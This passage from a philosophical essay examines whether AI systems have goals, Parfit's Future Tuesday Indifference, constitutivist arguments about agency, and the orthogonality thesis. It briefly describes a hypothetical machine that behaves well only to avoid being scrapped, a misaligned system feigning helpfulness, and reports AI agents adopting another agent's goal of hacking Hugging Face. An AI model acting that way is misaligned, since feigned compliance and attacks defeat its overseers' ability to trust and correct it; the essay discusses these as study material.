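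He doesn't think researchers have to settle whether a machine has a mind before they look for its goals. In his view, a thermostat plausibly has the goal of bringing a room to 70 degrees, even if it has no desires in the ordinary sense. By that standard, making paperclips can certainly be a machine's goal, whether or not the machine acts for a reason.

### Ascribing goals to current AI systems

Large AI systems have no labelled record of what they expect or want, so researchers still rely heavily on behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) suggests that if we take Dennett's intentional stance seriously, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. This evidence may show that a system has goals without showing which ones. Until 2040, treating the machine with the levers as a date switcher is just as useful as treating it as a clip lover,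 provided we only ever offer it A and B.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that there is no "ground truth" about which of several equally predictive attributions is correct. It also explains why language models are harder to interpret than animals. We can usually reasonably guess that an animal doing something puzzling is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, but nobody has a similar list for language models. When a person says one thing and does another, we can often tell from what she does which she really believes. A model that only holds conversations may contradict itself without doing anything else that would show which statement it believes. Models that write software or carry out tasks give an interpreter more evidence.

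Even if we know what a system is trying to achieve, its past behaviour may not tell us what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI's goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. It has learned the exact success rates for ordinary patients, 40 per cent on the first treatment and 60 per cent on the second, so it will prescribe them the second. Now it has to treat patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure.

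Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs about causes that agree on everything the AI has observed so far. Under one set, 20 per cent of the new patients would do well on the first treatment and 80 per cent on the second. Under the other, the figures are 80 per cent and 40 per cent, so the AI would change to the first treatment. Nobody can tell from the AI's record which set of beliefs it has. An observer who saw it change might easily conclude that its goal had changed, when it was pursuing the same goal in a new situation.

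They also prove that behaviour sometimes does let an observer rule out a choice in advance, especially if the new conditions were already common in the situations she observed. But they assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, and that the AI always does what is best according to its own model of the world. An interpreter who also has to work out the goal can usually rule out fewer choices.

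Good behaviour may also be a means to something else. Suppose the machine makes paperclips only because the factory scraps machines that don't. It will pass every test the factory sets, as long as it thinks failing would get it scrapped. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that this problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goals may be helpful as long as helping serves those goals. This is one reason to examine a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

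*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure whether an AI system has goals or beliefs. It rejects the idea that only the human operator can have goals. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took on the goal, given to them by another AI agent, of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

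The same work compares two definitions of an agent. Both include a model of the world and of how the agent's actions change it, but one represents the agent's goal as a utility function and the other as a probability distribution. To measure a real system's goal with the first definition, researchers would also need a way to tell which utility function the system has. The example of the machine with the levers shows that many utility functions can fit the same choices.

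## Is a coherent agent with bizarre goals irrational?

An engineer who has established that a machine wants paperclips for their own sake may still think that desire irrational. Hume's test gives her no grounds for this if the machine has no false beliefs about paperclips or how to make them. Derek Parfit thought Hume's test too lenient. In *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that a preference can be irrational without resting on a factual mistake. His main example is a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, an attitude Parfit called Future Tuesday Indifference.

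Parfit took care to remove anything that might excuse the man. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt much more than one on Wednesday, that he himself will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a conventional calendar. He isn't doing penance or trying to toughen himself up, either of which could be a reason to choose the worse pain. The only explanation he can give for preferring agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday is that the agony will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this was no reason at all, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

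Parfit didn't think every odd preference is irrational. Many people hate the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He even admired a whim Thomas Nagel had imagined, the desire that there be parsley on the moon. He objected to caring about some pains less than others because of an arbitrary line. Another of his characters cares half as much about anything more than a year away. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, since half of three is less than two.

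In *Interview Derek Parfit*, Parfit (1995) compared Future Tuesday Indifference with a milder bias that most people have, which is to care less about pains that are further off. He said that putting off an ordeal doesn't make it any less painful when it comes, "or any less ours".

### Weights for the days of the week

We can write the man's preference as a weighted sum. If *p*(*d*) is the amount of pain a plan involves on day *d*, then

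badness of a plan = Σ *w*(*d*) × *p*(*d*), summed over all days *d*

where the weight *w*(*d*) is 0 if *d* is a Tuesday and 1 if it is any other day. A prudent person gives every day a weight of 1. Both of them choose the plan with the lower total.

| Plan | Pain | Badness for a prudent person | Badness for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation on Tuesday | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Operation on Wednesday | 1 | 1 | 1 |

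Because the sum gives each plan a single number, the man's preferences are complete and transitive. They also cover gambles. A one in a hundred chance of the mild pain on Wednesday has an expected badness of 0.01, while certain agony on Tuesday still scores 0, so he would take the agony. This choice is startling, but it is consistent with all his others. No one could get him to pay for a series of changes that brought him back to where he began, because he pays only for changes that lower his total, and the plan he started with can't have a lower total than itself.

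That holds only if his weights stay the same, but in Parfit's description the weight on Tuesday rises to 1 when Tuesday comes. Suppose he would pay up to £100 to avoid one unit of pain, and his clinic charges £50 to move an appointment. His operation is booked for Wednesday, and on Monday he pays £50 to move it to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he faces ten units of pain that day or one the next, so he pays another £50 to move the operation back to Wednesday. He has spent £100 to get the appointment he already had. On Wednesday he will pay to put the operation off until the following Tuesday, and he could go on like this for years, spending £100 a week and never having the operation.

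If he sees this coming, he could leave the original booking alone, but then he will have a pain on Wednesday that he would have paid on Monday to avoid. He could instead pay a further £40 on Monday to make the Tuesday booking final, but then on Tuesday he will go through agony that he would have paid £900 to exchange for a mild pain the next day.

He suffers these losses because his preferences reverse, like a dieter who keeps buying cakes and throwing them away. The losses give him a reason to want stable preferences. But he could get those either by always caring about Tuesdays or by never caring about them, even on Tuesdays, and the losses give him no reason to choose one over the other.

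### Street's defence and Chappell's machine

Sharon Street defended the man who never cares about Tuesdays in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). Richard Chappell's "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) sets out her argument and then criticises it. Street noticed that if the man's preferences reverse, his earlier and later selves conflict. Chappell adds that this makes the case hard to judge, because it is almost as if a different agent took over the man's body every Tuesday. We may be reacting to the cruelty of arranging agony for this other agent rather than to any irrationality.

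Street therefore asks us to imagine in detail a man, Indy, whose indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. Some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain but it doesn't trouble him, much as a Buddhist monk might stay calm while hot coals burned him. He is just as calm when he anticipates or remembers those pains. Indy seems very strange if we follow him through such a Tuesday, but it is hard to say what mistake he is making.

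Chappell objects that Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. Like everyone else, he prefers to have his pains when they will bother him least, which for him is on Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way of telling the time, he could notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. Parfit's man would have to know which day it was before he could be indifferent to anything because of it.

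To separate the day from the suffering, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. One session produces intense suffering on a Tuesday, and the machine keeps the agent from detaching himself from the pain, perhaps by first convincing him that it is Wednesday. The other produces moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If the amounts of suffering are 10 and 5, someone who gives suffering on Tuesdays no weight counts the sessions as 0 and 5 and must choose Tuesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering and isn't indifferent to Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man first seemed.

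Street could accept Indy's choice of Tuesday and deny that he is making a mistake. He will beg for the machine to stop, but only because he thinks it is Wednesday, and we often discount desires that rest on false beliefs. This reply isn't very convincing, because a person in agony seems to have a reason to want it to end even if they are wrong about what day it is.

Street has a better reply in the original use of the experience machine. Robert Nozick invented it in 1974 to suggest that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Many of us would refuse to spend our lives in a machine that gave us a perfect illusion of having friends. So two experiences can feel exactly the same and still matter differently to a reasonable person. Chappell can answer that it is worth caring whether one's friends are real, but not what day of the week it is. Most people will agree with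 him, but Street and Parfit disagree about what is worth caring about, and the thought experiment doesn't independently support his answer.

Or Street could let Indy choose Wednesday. She would then have to admit that he isn't an example of Future Tuesday Indifference in Chappell's strict sense. But she could still say that Indy, a consistent agent we can easily imagine, isn't irrational, and that we should be cautious about judging an agent who does fit Chappell's definition, because we have so little idea what it would be like to be him.

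Two years earlier, Chappell's *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) had criticised the preference in a way that seems to rely less on such verdicts. It argued that the preference is ad hoc and doesn't treat like cases alike, so the man's desires would be more coherent if he cared about Tuesdays as he does about other days. Coherence in this sense requires more than consistency, since the weighted sum is already consistent. But two pains are alike in the relevant way only if the day makes no difference, and the man thinks it does. He could also treat all his pains alike by giving every day a weight of 0. That would be even simpler, but few people would find it more reasonable. To recommend the prudent person's weights over these, Chappell needs the further claim that pain is worth avoiding.

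### Caligula and the man who counts grass

Parfit's man harms only himself, but Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose only policy in life is to make other people suffer as much as possible (Sommavilla de Souza Barros, 2019, *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*). This example challenges philosophers who think that an agent's values are justified if they are consistent with one another. Asking this Caligula how he would like to be tortured would be useless, because he can say that he would hate it but has no policy of sparing people what they hate.

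*Objectivity and Truth* (2010) distinguishes three theories by how they respond to a coherent agent who aims to torture people. Followers of Kant say that no such agent could exist, because they think that being an agent already commits one to certain values. Followers of Hume think he could exist and could have a reason to torture people. Realists, who believe in values that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, agree that he could exist but say he would be wrong to act on his aims.

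In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls defined a person's good in terms of the plan of life that it would be rational for that person to follow. He also thought that people generally get more enjoyment from activities that draw on their more complex abilities. The grass counter is an exception to this generalisation, and Rawls used him to show that the definition didn't depend on it. If the man really enjoys nothing else and nobody can change him, a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass, so that is his good. Rawls accepted this conclusion, though other philosophers have since treated the example as an objection to views like his.

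The grass counter gets some pleasure from his hobby, so he is easier to defend than someone who counts sand without enjoying it. He is also a better test than Caligula of whether a final goal can be unreasonable. Caligula horrifies us mostly because of what happens to his victims, and we can condemn him for that, and lock him up, without deciding whether he is irrational. Nobody suffers when a man counts grass, so if something is wrong with his goal, it must be that counting grass isn't worth a lifetime's attention.

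### Do reasons depend on what an agent already values?

Street thinks bizarre goals can give an agent reasons to act. On her view, which Mitchell (2023) defends in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, a person's reasons follow from her own evaluations together with the facts. People can still be wrong about their reasons. Mitchell discusses Chaucer's Pardoner, who sells fake relics to the poor. The Pardoner might think it wrong for someone to swindle his parents out of their savings, without noticing that he does the same to other people's parents. But if Caligula has all the facts, sees everything his values imply, and still values only suffering, Street accepts that he has reason to cause it.

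Philosophers call views of this kind subjectivist. Parfit, an objectivist, held that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whether or not they care about it beforehand, and that a person who lacks this concern is failing to respond to a reason. An objectivist can accept that there is more than one correct way to live. Parfit didn't object to people's whims, and thought only some ends and patterns of concern were unreasonable regardless of what a person values.

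Parfit's main argument against subjectivism begins with someone who will be in agony later and doesn't care about it now. If reasons come only from what the person wants now, he has no reason to prevent the agony. Parfit thought the person obviously does have a reason, and concluded that subjectivism is false. David Sobel, who is a subjectivist, agrees that the person has a reason but thinks subjectivists can say so too. Shemmer (2020) explains in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Sobel adds a principle that transfers reasons from the future to the present. If I will later have a reason to get something, I have a reason now to help myself get it.

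Under Sobel's principle, Parfit's man has a reason on Monday to keep his Wednesday appointment, because on Tuesday he will want the agony to stop and so will have a reason to escape it. He should count the operations as 10 and 1, like the prudent person. The principle gives no grounds for criticizing Indy, because he will never mind his Tuesday pains. Sobel would probably deny that Indy is ever in agony on a Tuesday, since he thinks agony is by definition something a person dislikes at the time.

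Shemmer, another subjectivist, rejects the principle. He imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only to make money. That life doesn't appeal to him now, but Sobel's principle implies that he already has a reason to help his future self get rich. Sobel defends the principle by saying it helps people serve their own concerns. Shemmer replies that this defense assumes a person's future concerns already count in the present, which is the point at issue.

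Shemmer also doubts that people's intuitions are as firm as Parfit and Sobel think. His example is a young climber who leaps from rock to rock without a rope and doesn't care that a fall could leave him in terrible pain. Shemmer thinks we treat such future pains sometimes as strong reasons, sometimes as weak ones and sometimes as no reason at all, and that we don't regard this variation as irrational. But the climber may not be a good comparison, because he gets a thrill out of the risk and will probably be fine. Parfit's man is certain to be in agony, and all he gets for it is avoiding a mild pain the next day.

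Shemmer and Sobel argue about what subjectivism implies, and people on any side can assess their arguments. Whether agony on a Tuesday really matters is a different kind of question. Nothing in the weighted sum shows that 0 is the wrong weight for that agony. Parfit relied on his readers to see that it is wrong, and Street tried to weaken that impression by describing the man more fully.

Street argued similarly about agents like Caligula. Any human with his aims would almost certainly be confused, misinformed or self-deceived, so we tend to assume he is making a mistake. According to Mitchell, Street thought a fully coherent eccentric would look "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being". Mitchell thinks our intuitions change once we take this seriously. He imagines intelligent spiders in another galaxy that eat their mates, and says we wouldn't accuse them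 of a moral error. The parallel isn't close, because eating a mate is part of the spiders' way of life, while Caligula aims at suffering for its own sake. We could also think some of the spiders' goals are foolish even if human morality doesn't bind them.

We have a little evidence about how widely people share such intuitions. In a 2011 study, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people are more willing to say that neither side in a moral disagreement is mistaken when the two sides come from very different cultures or ways of life. Sommavilla de Souza Barros thinks this may make it easier to accept a justified Caligula. But he points out that a large minority in such studies still say at least one side must be wrong, and that finding out what people think of a coherent Caligula would require asking them about him. Their answers would show only what people believe about reasons, even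 if everyone agreed.

Street has an argument that doesn't depend on whether Caligula seems mistaken to us. In *Moral Lottery* (2011), Chappell quotes her as saying that if there were a truth about reasons independent of what anyone values, we would probably be "among the unlucky ones" who are hopeless at recognising it, like Caligula and the grass counter. Each has coherent values and is presumably as confident in them as we are in ours. If only one of the countless possible sets of values is correct, believing it is ours looks like believing we hold the winning ticket in an enormous lottery.

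Chappell replies that we give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know how a lottery works. We have no comparable reason to think that every possible set of values is equally likely to be correct. We might reasonably start out thinking that suffering is much more likely to be bad than counting grass is to be the point of life. This is a good answer to the claim about odds, but Caligula could also use it and start out just as confident that suffering is good. An objectivist has to say that our starting point is more reasonable than his, even though neither of us could show whose is more reasonable without relying on the values we already have. Street thinks this is a reason to give up on independent truths about value. Parfit could reply that beliefs about the physical world also have to start somewhere, and that the possibility of a coherent madman doesn't make us doubt them.

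### Irrational but capable

If Parfit was right, the man in his example ignores a reason that a fully rational person would see. Bostrom recognised that this would not contradict the orthogonality thesis, because the man could still plan as well as anyone.

Suppose the man whose weights never change needs twenty painful treatments. He will look for a clinic that is open on Tuesdays, check that no session could run past midnight, and perhaps book one in a city further west, where his Tuesday will last a few hours longer. To do this well, he has to foresee problems and compare plans as carefully as a prudent patient would. If we changed his weight for Tuesdays from 0 to 1, he would look for different appointments, but he wouldn't be any better at finding them.

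The man whose preferences reverse every week is less effective, because he keeps paying the clinic and never has his operation. So some kinds of irrationality make an agent less capable. But Parfit's criticism also applies to a man whose preferences are consistent. Even if philosophers proved that Caligula's aim was irrational, a consistent Caligula would be no worse at planning how to achieve it.

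## Does being an agent require having particular goals?

The Kantians who deny that a coherent Caligula could exist accept a form of constitutivism, the view that being an agent requires having certain aims or being subject to certain norms. If they are right, no agent's goals are wholly arbitrary.

In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) explains the idea with chess. A player may pass up a quick checkmate to prolong the game or teach her opponent a move. But if she makes no effort to reach checkmate, she is only moving pieces around. Checkmate is therefore a constitutive aim of chess, meaning that everyone who plays has it and that having it is part of what makes their activity chess. If aiming at something also gives a person reason to do what would achieve it, every player has a reason to take the queen when that brings checkmate closer. Constitutivists think that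 action itself has an aim or principle like this, which would give reasons to everyone who acts, whatever else they want.

It is hard to see what aim all actions could share, since going for a swim and robbing a shop have little in common. Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman each proposed an answer. We can test their arguments by imagining a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. It forecasts the tides, orders spare parts before the old ones wear out, and does only what helps with the count.

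### Gewirth on freedom and well-being

Gewirth thought that every agent needs freedom and well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that by freedom he meant control over one's behaviour through one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being is whatever a person needs to act successfully in general, from life and health to education and self-esteem. From an agent's own point of view, his argument runs roughly as follows:

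1. I act for purposes that I consider worth achieving.
2. I can't achieve them without freedom and well-being, so I must have both.
3. Other people therefore ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, and every other agent can say the same.
6. So all agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

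A burglar can accept the first step, because he thinks stealing is worth doing. The right he claims at step 4 is based only on his own interests, and the argument doesn't involve morality until he has to grant the same right to the people he robs.

Step 3 of the argument is the most open to objection, because it moves from a need to a demand on other people. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth argues that an agent who rejects this step contradicts himself. If he denies that others ought not to interfere with his freedom, he accepts that they may take it away, although he has already said that he must have it. Martin Golding objected that an amoralist would neither assert nor deny this, because he doesn't think in terms of rights. Gewirth replied that even an amoralist whose life is in danger will think he ought to do whatever would save him. He must then think that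 he ought to be free to do it, and therefore that others ought not to stop him.

The last part of this reply doesn't seem to follow. A chess player may think that she ought to take the queen, and that she will lose if her opponent moves it first, but she doesn't conclude that her opponent ought to leave it there. Similarly, the sand counter can work out that it needs people to stay off the beach, and put up a fence, without thinking that anyone owes it an empty beach, and so without claiming a right that it would have to extend to others.

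Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, asks why someone with a particular purpose would claim a right to what agents need in general. A person might need a personal trainer to climb the Matterhorn, but Gewirth didn't think that climbers must claim a right to one. Bauhn answers that prudent people know their purposes may change, and want to be able to achieve their later purposes too. This is true of most people, but the sand counter wants to be able to do other things only if that would help it count sand.

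Armstrong reports in *General Purpose Intelligence* that A. Kornai has used Gewirth's argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI systems. The argument is attractive for this purpose because, if it applies to every agent, it applies to machines too. But even if every step were valid, Gewirth would have shown only what a consistent agent must accept, not whether a machine that accepted it would act differently.

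### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Korsgaard, in her 1992 Tanner Lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, began with the human ability to step back from a desire. She thought that other animals simply act on their desires, while a person can ask whether a desire is really a reason to do anything. Her argument can be set out like this:

1. When I reflect on a desire, I can't act on it unless I take it to be a reason.
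2. I decide which desires are reasons by relying on some conception of who I am, for example a friend or a member of a religion.
3. I need such a conception because I am human, meaning a creature that can't act without reasons.
4. If I treat any of these identities as a source of reasons, I must therefore value my own humanity.
5. So I must value the humanity of other people.

Step 4 is the most open to objection. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), Korsgaard acknowledges that readers have not seen why something must be valuable just because all value depends on it. For instance, people need a nervous system to enjoy a meal, but they don't have to enjoy the nervous system itself.

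Korsgaard now defends this step differently. She thinks valuing a person means treating what matters to them as worth pursuing, so if I pursue something only because it matters to me, I show that I value myself. This is plausible for someone who spends Sundays on a hobby. But a botanist trying to save a rare orchid needn't think that her caring about it is what makes its survival important. The sand counter is an extreme case, since it would let itself be scrapped if a faster machine would take over the count.

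Korsgaard also admitted that consistency alone doesn't get anyone from step 4 to step 5. Consistency makes me accept that your humanity gives you reasons, but not that it gives me any. To get to step 5, she turned to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could understand. She thought that reasons can't be private either, and pointed out that I can make you stop by calling your name. This may show that other people can always understand my reasons, but a general can understand why the enemy needs a bridge and still have every reason to blow it up.

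The sand counter may never reach these later steps, because it may never ask whether its desire for a count is a reason to act. It would then be like one of Korsgaard's animals, however well it planned. If it did ask, it could answer that it is a sand counter and that counting sand is what sand counters do. Korsgaard accepted that the first two steps leave open which identity someone should adopt, and a person could even think of herself as the slave of her passions.

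Katsafanas describes a later argument of Korsgaard's, based on the idea that an action must come from a person as a whole. She claims that people become fully unified only by following Kant's categorical imperative, which requires them to act only on principles they could will as laws. People with many competing desires may well need some principle to unify them, but a machine with a single final goal has no competing final goals to unify.

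### Velleman on making sense to oneself

Velleman, in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, also argues that people can act for reasons only because action has an aim of its own. Since he rejects the guise of the good, he doesn't think that this aim is the good. On his view, people who act are trying to understand what they are doing. Katsafanas reconstructs the argument along these lines:

1. People who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves.
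2. The best explanation is that they want to know what they are doing, and satisfy this desire by doing what they expect to do.
3. This desire therefore helps to cause every action, and is part of what makes it an action.
4. So action aims at self-understanding.
5. Aims provide reasons, so everyone who acts has a reason to do what they would understand themselves doing.

Suppose I want some coffee. I know what I am doing if I pour myself a cup, but not if I find myself pouring the whole pot down the sink. Velleman thinks that the desire to avoid this sort of bafflement steers people towards the cup. In *Discussion on the Possibility of Practical Reason*, he says that something makes sense to someone, as he uses the phrase, when that person can explain it.

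The argument is weakest at step 2, because there are other explanations of how people know what they are doing. Perhaps I know that I am going to the kitchen just because I have decided to go there, and would know it even with no interest in understanding myself. Velleman could point out that people often stop short when they forget why they came into a room, but they may stop because they no longer know what to do next.

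Even if Velleman is right, his view rules out very few goals. The sand counter can easily explain why it counts, since it wants to know how many grains there are. It would find it harder to explain stopping. Velleman claimed only that the norms he derives "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it". When people find their own cruelty hard to make sense of, this is presumably because it doesn't fit with their sympathy and other feelings, which the sand counter lacks.

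The machine might not care about understanding itself at all, and might keep track of its arms only to avoid counting a grain twice. Velleman could then deny that it is really acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* explains that philosophers who argue this way often distinguish full-fledged action from "mere activity". But the machine would count just as accurately whether we called its counting action or mere activity.

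### Smith's change of mind

Michael Smith once hoped to show that desires can be open to rational criticism without relying on an aim that all agents share. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that something is desirable if everyone would want it once their desires were beyond rational criticism. He expected all fully rational agents to converge on the same desires, and he meant every possible agent, because even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure, that could be an accident. He hoped that as people became better informed and better at arguing, they would revise their beliefs about what is desirable, and their desires would follow.

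Smith now thinks this answer was wrong. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's arguments and make their beliefs and desires as coherent as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon accepts a theory that utilitarians reject. One of them may have started from bad premises, but Smith can't say which without already knowing what fully rational agents would want, and he had hoped to learn that from their agreement.

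Smith's new argument starts with what agents are. Some kinds of thing have their own standard for what counts as a good one. A good parasite, for example, gets plenty of nourishment from its host, whether or not we like parasites. Smith thinks we can rank agents in a similar way, because they have desires and form beliefs about how to satisfy them. The ideal agent does what she has most reason to do, and would also do so if circumstances were different.

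Followers of Hume think that an agent's reasons depend only on her own desires, provided these are coherent and she knows how to satisfy them. Smith argues that if this is right, her success would be fragile. Something she wants on Monday might lead her to ruin her chances of getting what she wants on Friday. Other people might also get in her way, unless their desires happened to fit with hers, she could overpower them, or they were too far away to affect her.

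Smith therefore gives the ideal agent two further desires. She must want everyone to be able to find out how to satisfy their desires and to satisfy them, and she must want not to interfere when they use these abilities, as long as they aren't interfering with anyone else. Everyone around her must be ideal as well. She then poses no threat to her later self, and other people pose no threat to her. Smith thinks anyone who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism, so these desires give everyone who has normative reasons a reason to help and not to interfere. He no longer minds if people's other desires are arbitrary, because this allows them to choose how to live, so an ideal agent could spend her free time counting sand.

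This argument is weakest where Smith moves from what makes an agent secure to what she must want. The sand counter benefits when other people leave it alone, but it may gain nothing by leaving them alone. Parasites would feed more reliably if they all kept off one another's hosts, but a parasite that successfully raids its neighbour's host isn't a worse parasite. Smith could reply that a community of ideal agents sets the standard for each of its members. A follower of Hume would ask why the standard for one agent should include what is good for the others.

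Smith's conclusion is also about ideal agents, and most agents aren't ideal. He counts great white sharks as agents because they have desires and some grasp of how to satisfy them. He doesn't think they have normative reasons, since they can't understand that anyone might criticise what they do. The sand counter could likewise be an agent without normative reasons, even if it plans brilliantly. If it does understand the criticism and carries on counting, it is still an agent, though a defective one by Smith's standard.

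### Could someone choose not to be an agent?

Suppose one of these arguments worked, and nothing counted as an agent unless it valued humanity. In 2006 David Enoch asked why anybody should care. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim agents must have. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) quotes a passage in which the shmagent tells Korsgaard, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess. Enoch thought that the aim of agency would likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and constitutivists can't get that reason from the aim itself.

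Ferrero replies that someone who asks whether there is a reason to be an agent is already acting as one, because she is looking for reasons and weighing them. A chess player, by contrast, can stop playing while she asks whether chess is worth playing. Even an agent who decides to stop being one for a while, say by making herself fall asleep, has to choose a means and carry it out. Enoch suggests that a shmagent might take part half-heartedly, without accepting the aims of agency as its own. Ferrero answers that people can go through the motions of chess without really playing, but they can't pretend to be agents without being agents, because pretending is itself something they do intentionally.

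Ferrero accepts that there can be beings who are completely indifferent to the standards of agency, but he thinks they can't challenge anybody. If one of them produced Enoch's speech, it would mean no more than if a parrot recited it.

Not all defenders of constitutivism rely on this reply. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if they have no further reason to be agents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) agrees that philosophers have made too much of Enoch's objection, but argues that both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority.

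Ferrero's reply applies only to what a person must do to ask Enoch's question. She must look for reasons and respond to them, but she needn't value humanity or want to make sense to herself. She can therefore ask why she should be an agent in Korsgaard's sense, and not just someone who responds to reasons, without undermining her question. Ferrero grants that the similarity between agents and shmagents could matter to this narrower challenge, which concerns particular accounts of agency rather than constitutivism in general.

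The sand counter doesn't challenge anyone, and it doesn't need to. It would behave like an agent every day, although Ferrero thinks that something indifferent to the standards of agency would do so for long only in extraordinary circumstances. This wouldn't be a coincidence, because the sand counter, like any agent, has to predict events and choose means. Even if constitutivists call it a shmagent, people on the beach will still have to deal with its fence.

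### What does planning require?

Katsafanas compares accounts of action with accounts of driving. If driving means operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, it is easy to prove that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights. But a man who speeds through red lights is obviously driving. If driving just means operating a vehicle, he counts as a driver, but we can no longer derive anything about red lights from the definition. Katsafanas thinks it would be astonishing if someone could start from the idea that action is movement directed at a goal and show that everyone has a reason to help others.

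Gewirth, Korsgaard and Velleman all assume more about agents than that, and much of what they assume is true of people. Most of us expect our purposes to change, can question our desires, and dislike not knowing what we are doing. We may therefore learn something about human beings from their arguments, even if the arguments don't apply to everything that can plan.

The most modest version of constitutivism that Katsafanas describes includes only the instrumental principle, that agents should take the means they know to be necessary for their ends when they can. The sand counter can't ignore this principle. If it knew it had to recharge its battery to keep counting and could easily do so, but never did, we would begin to doubt that it wanted to count the sand. An occasional lapse wouldn't matter, but it makes little sense to say that something is pursuing an end if it never does anything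 towards that end, even when it easily could.

This requirement concerns how an agent's goals are connected with what it does, and hardly restricts what the goals can be. It applies equally whether the machine is counting stars or curing diseases. It also explains why a planner with almost any goal would want power and working parts, though only as a means to that goal. The requirement does rule out a few goals. For example, nobody could pursue the goal of never taking a means to an end, because any step towards that goal would be a means to it.

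## What are the arguments that any intelligence can have any goal?

Several writers on AI have argued that nothing about intelligence would prevent a brilliant planner from caring only about paperclips. This goes further than saying that an agent can have almost any goal, since intelligence might rule out goals that agency alone allows. The writers don't all defend the same claim, and some of their arguments support weaker conclusions than readers draw from them.

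### From possible to likely

Bostrom claimed only that nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible. Armstrong thinks that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe, and that if people can build a superintelligence at all, they can probably build one with almost any goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends what he calls the strong form of the thesis, which holds that an agent with a strange goal needn't be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires.

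| Claim | What it implies about a brilliant planner that wants only paperclips | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | There is no contradiction in describing one | Bostrom |
| Physical possibility | One could exist in our universe | Armstrong |
| Buildability | People who could build an equally capable AI could build this one | Armstrong, with less confidence |
| No extra difficulty | It could be as efficient as any other agent, apart from the difficulty of making paperclips | Yudkowsky |
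| No correlation | We are as likely to get one as we are to get an equally capable AI with any other goal | None of the three |

The claims get stronger down the table, but only roughly. An efficient design might exist, for example, without anyone being able to find it.

The claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated differs from the others because it is about which goals are likely, not just which are possible. A typewriter can produce any string of letters, but most of what people type is words. Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values, so he can't have thought all goals equally likely. Yudkowsky says the thesis implies nothing about which AI systems researchers will want to build. It also doesn't establish which goals training makes likely.

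Readers often confuse these claims. For example, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario because it takes the thesis to assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. A commenter on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a copy of Yudkowsky's article, blames the thesis's defenders for the confusion. He thinks they interpret the thesis as "true-but-useless" when they have to defend it and as useful but implausible when they want to draw conclusions from it, perhaps without noticing the switch. A defender might start by pointing out that a paperclip maximiser is possible and end up expecting most AI systems to be about as strange.

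The charge is fair against anyone who reasons like that, but the claim about possibility is still useful against the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be kind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it in this modest way, to argue that an AI's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or any other particular thing. We need other evidence to judge how likely it is to care.

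### One planner, two goals

The most direct argument for the thesis comes from how a planning program can work. It predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the one with the highest expected utility:

chosen action = the *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

P contains the program's predictions, and U is its utility function. Because the predictions don't depend on U, a programmer could replace U without changing anything else.

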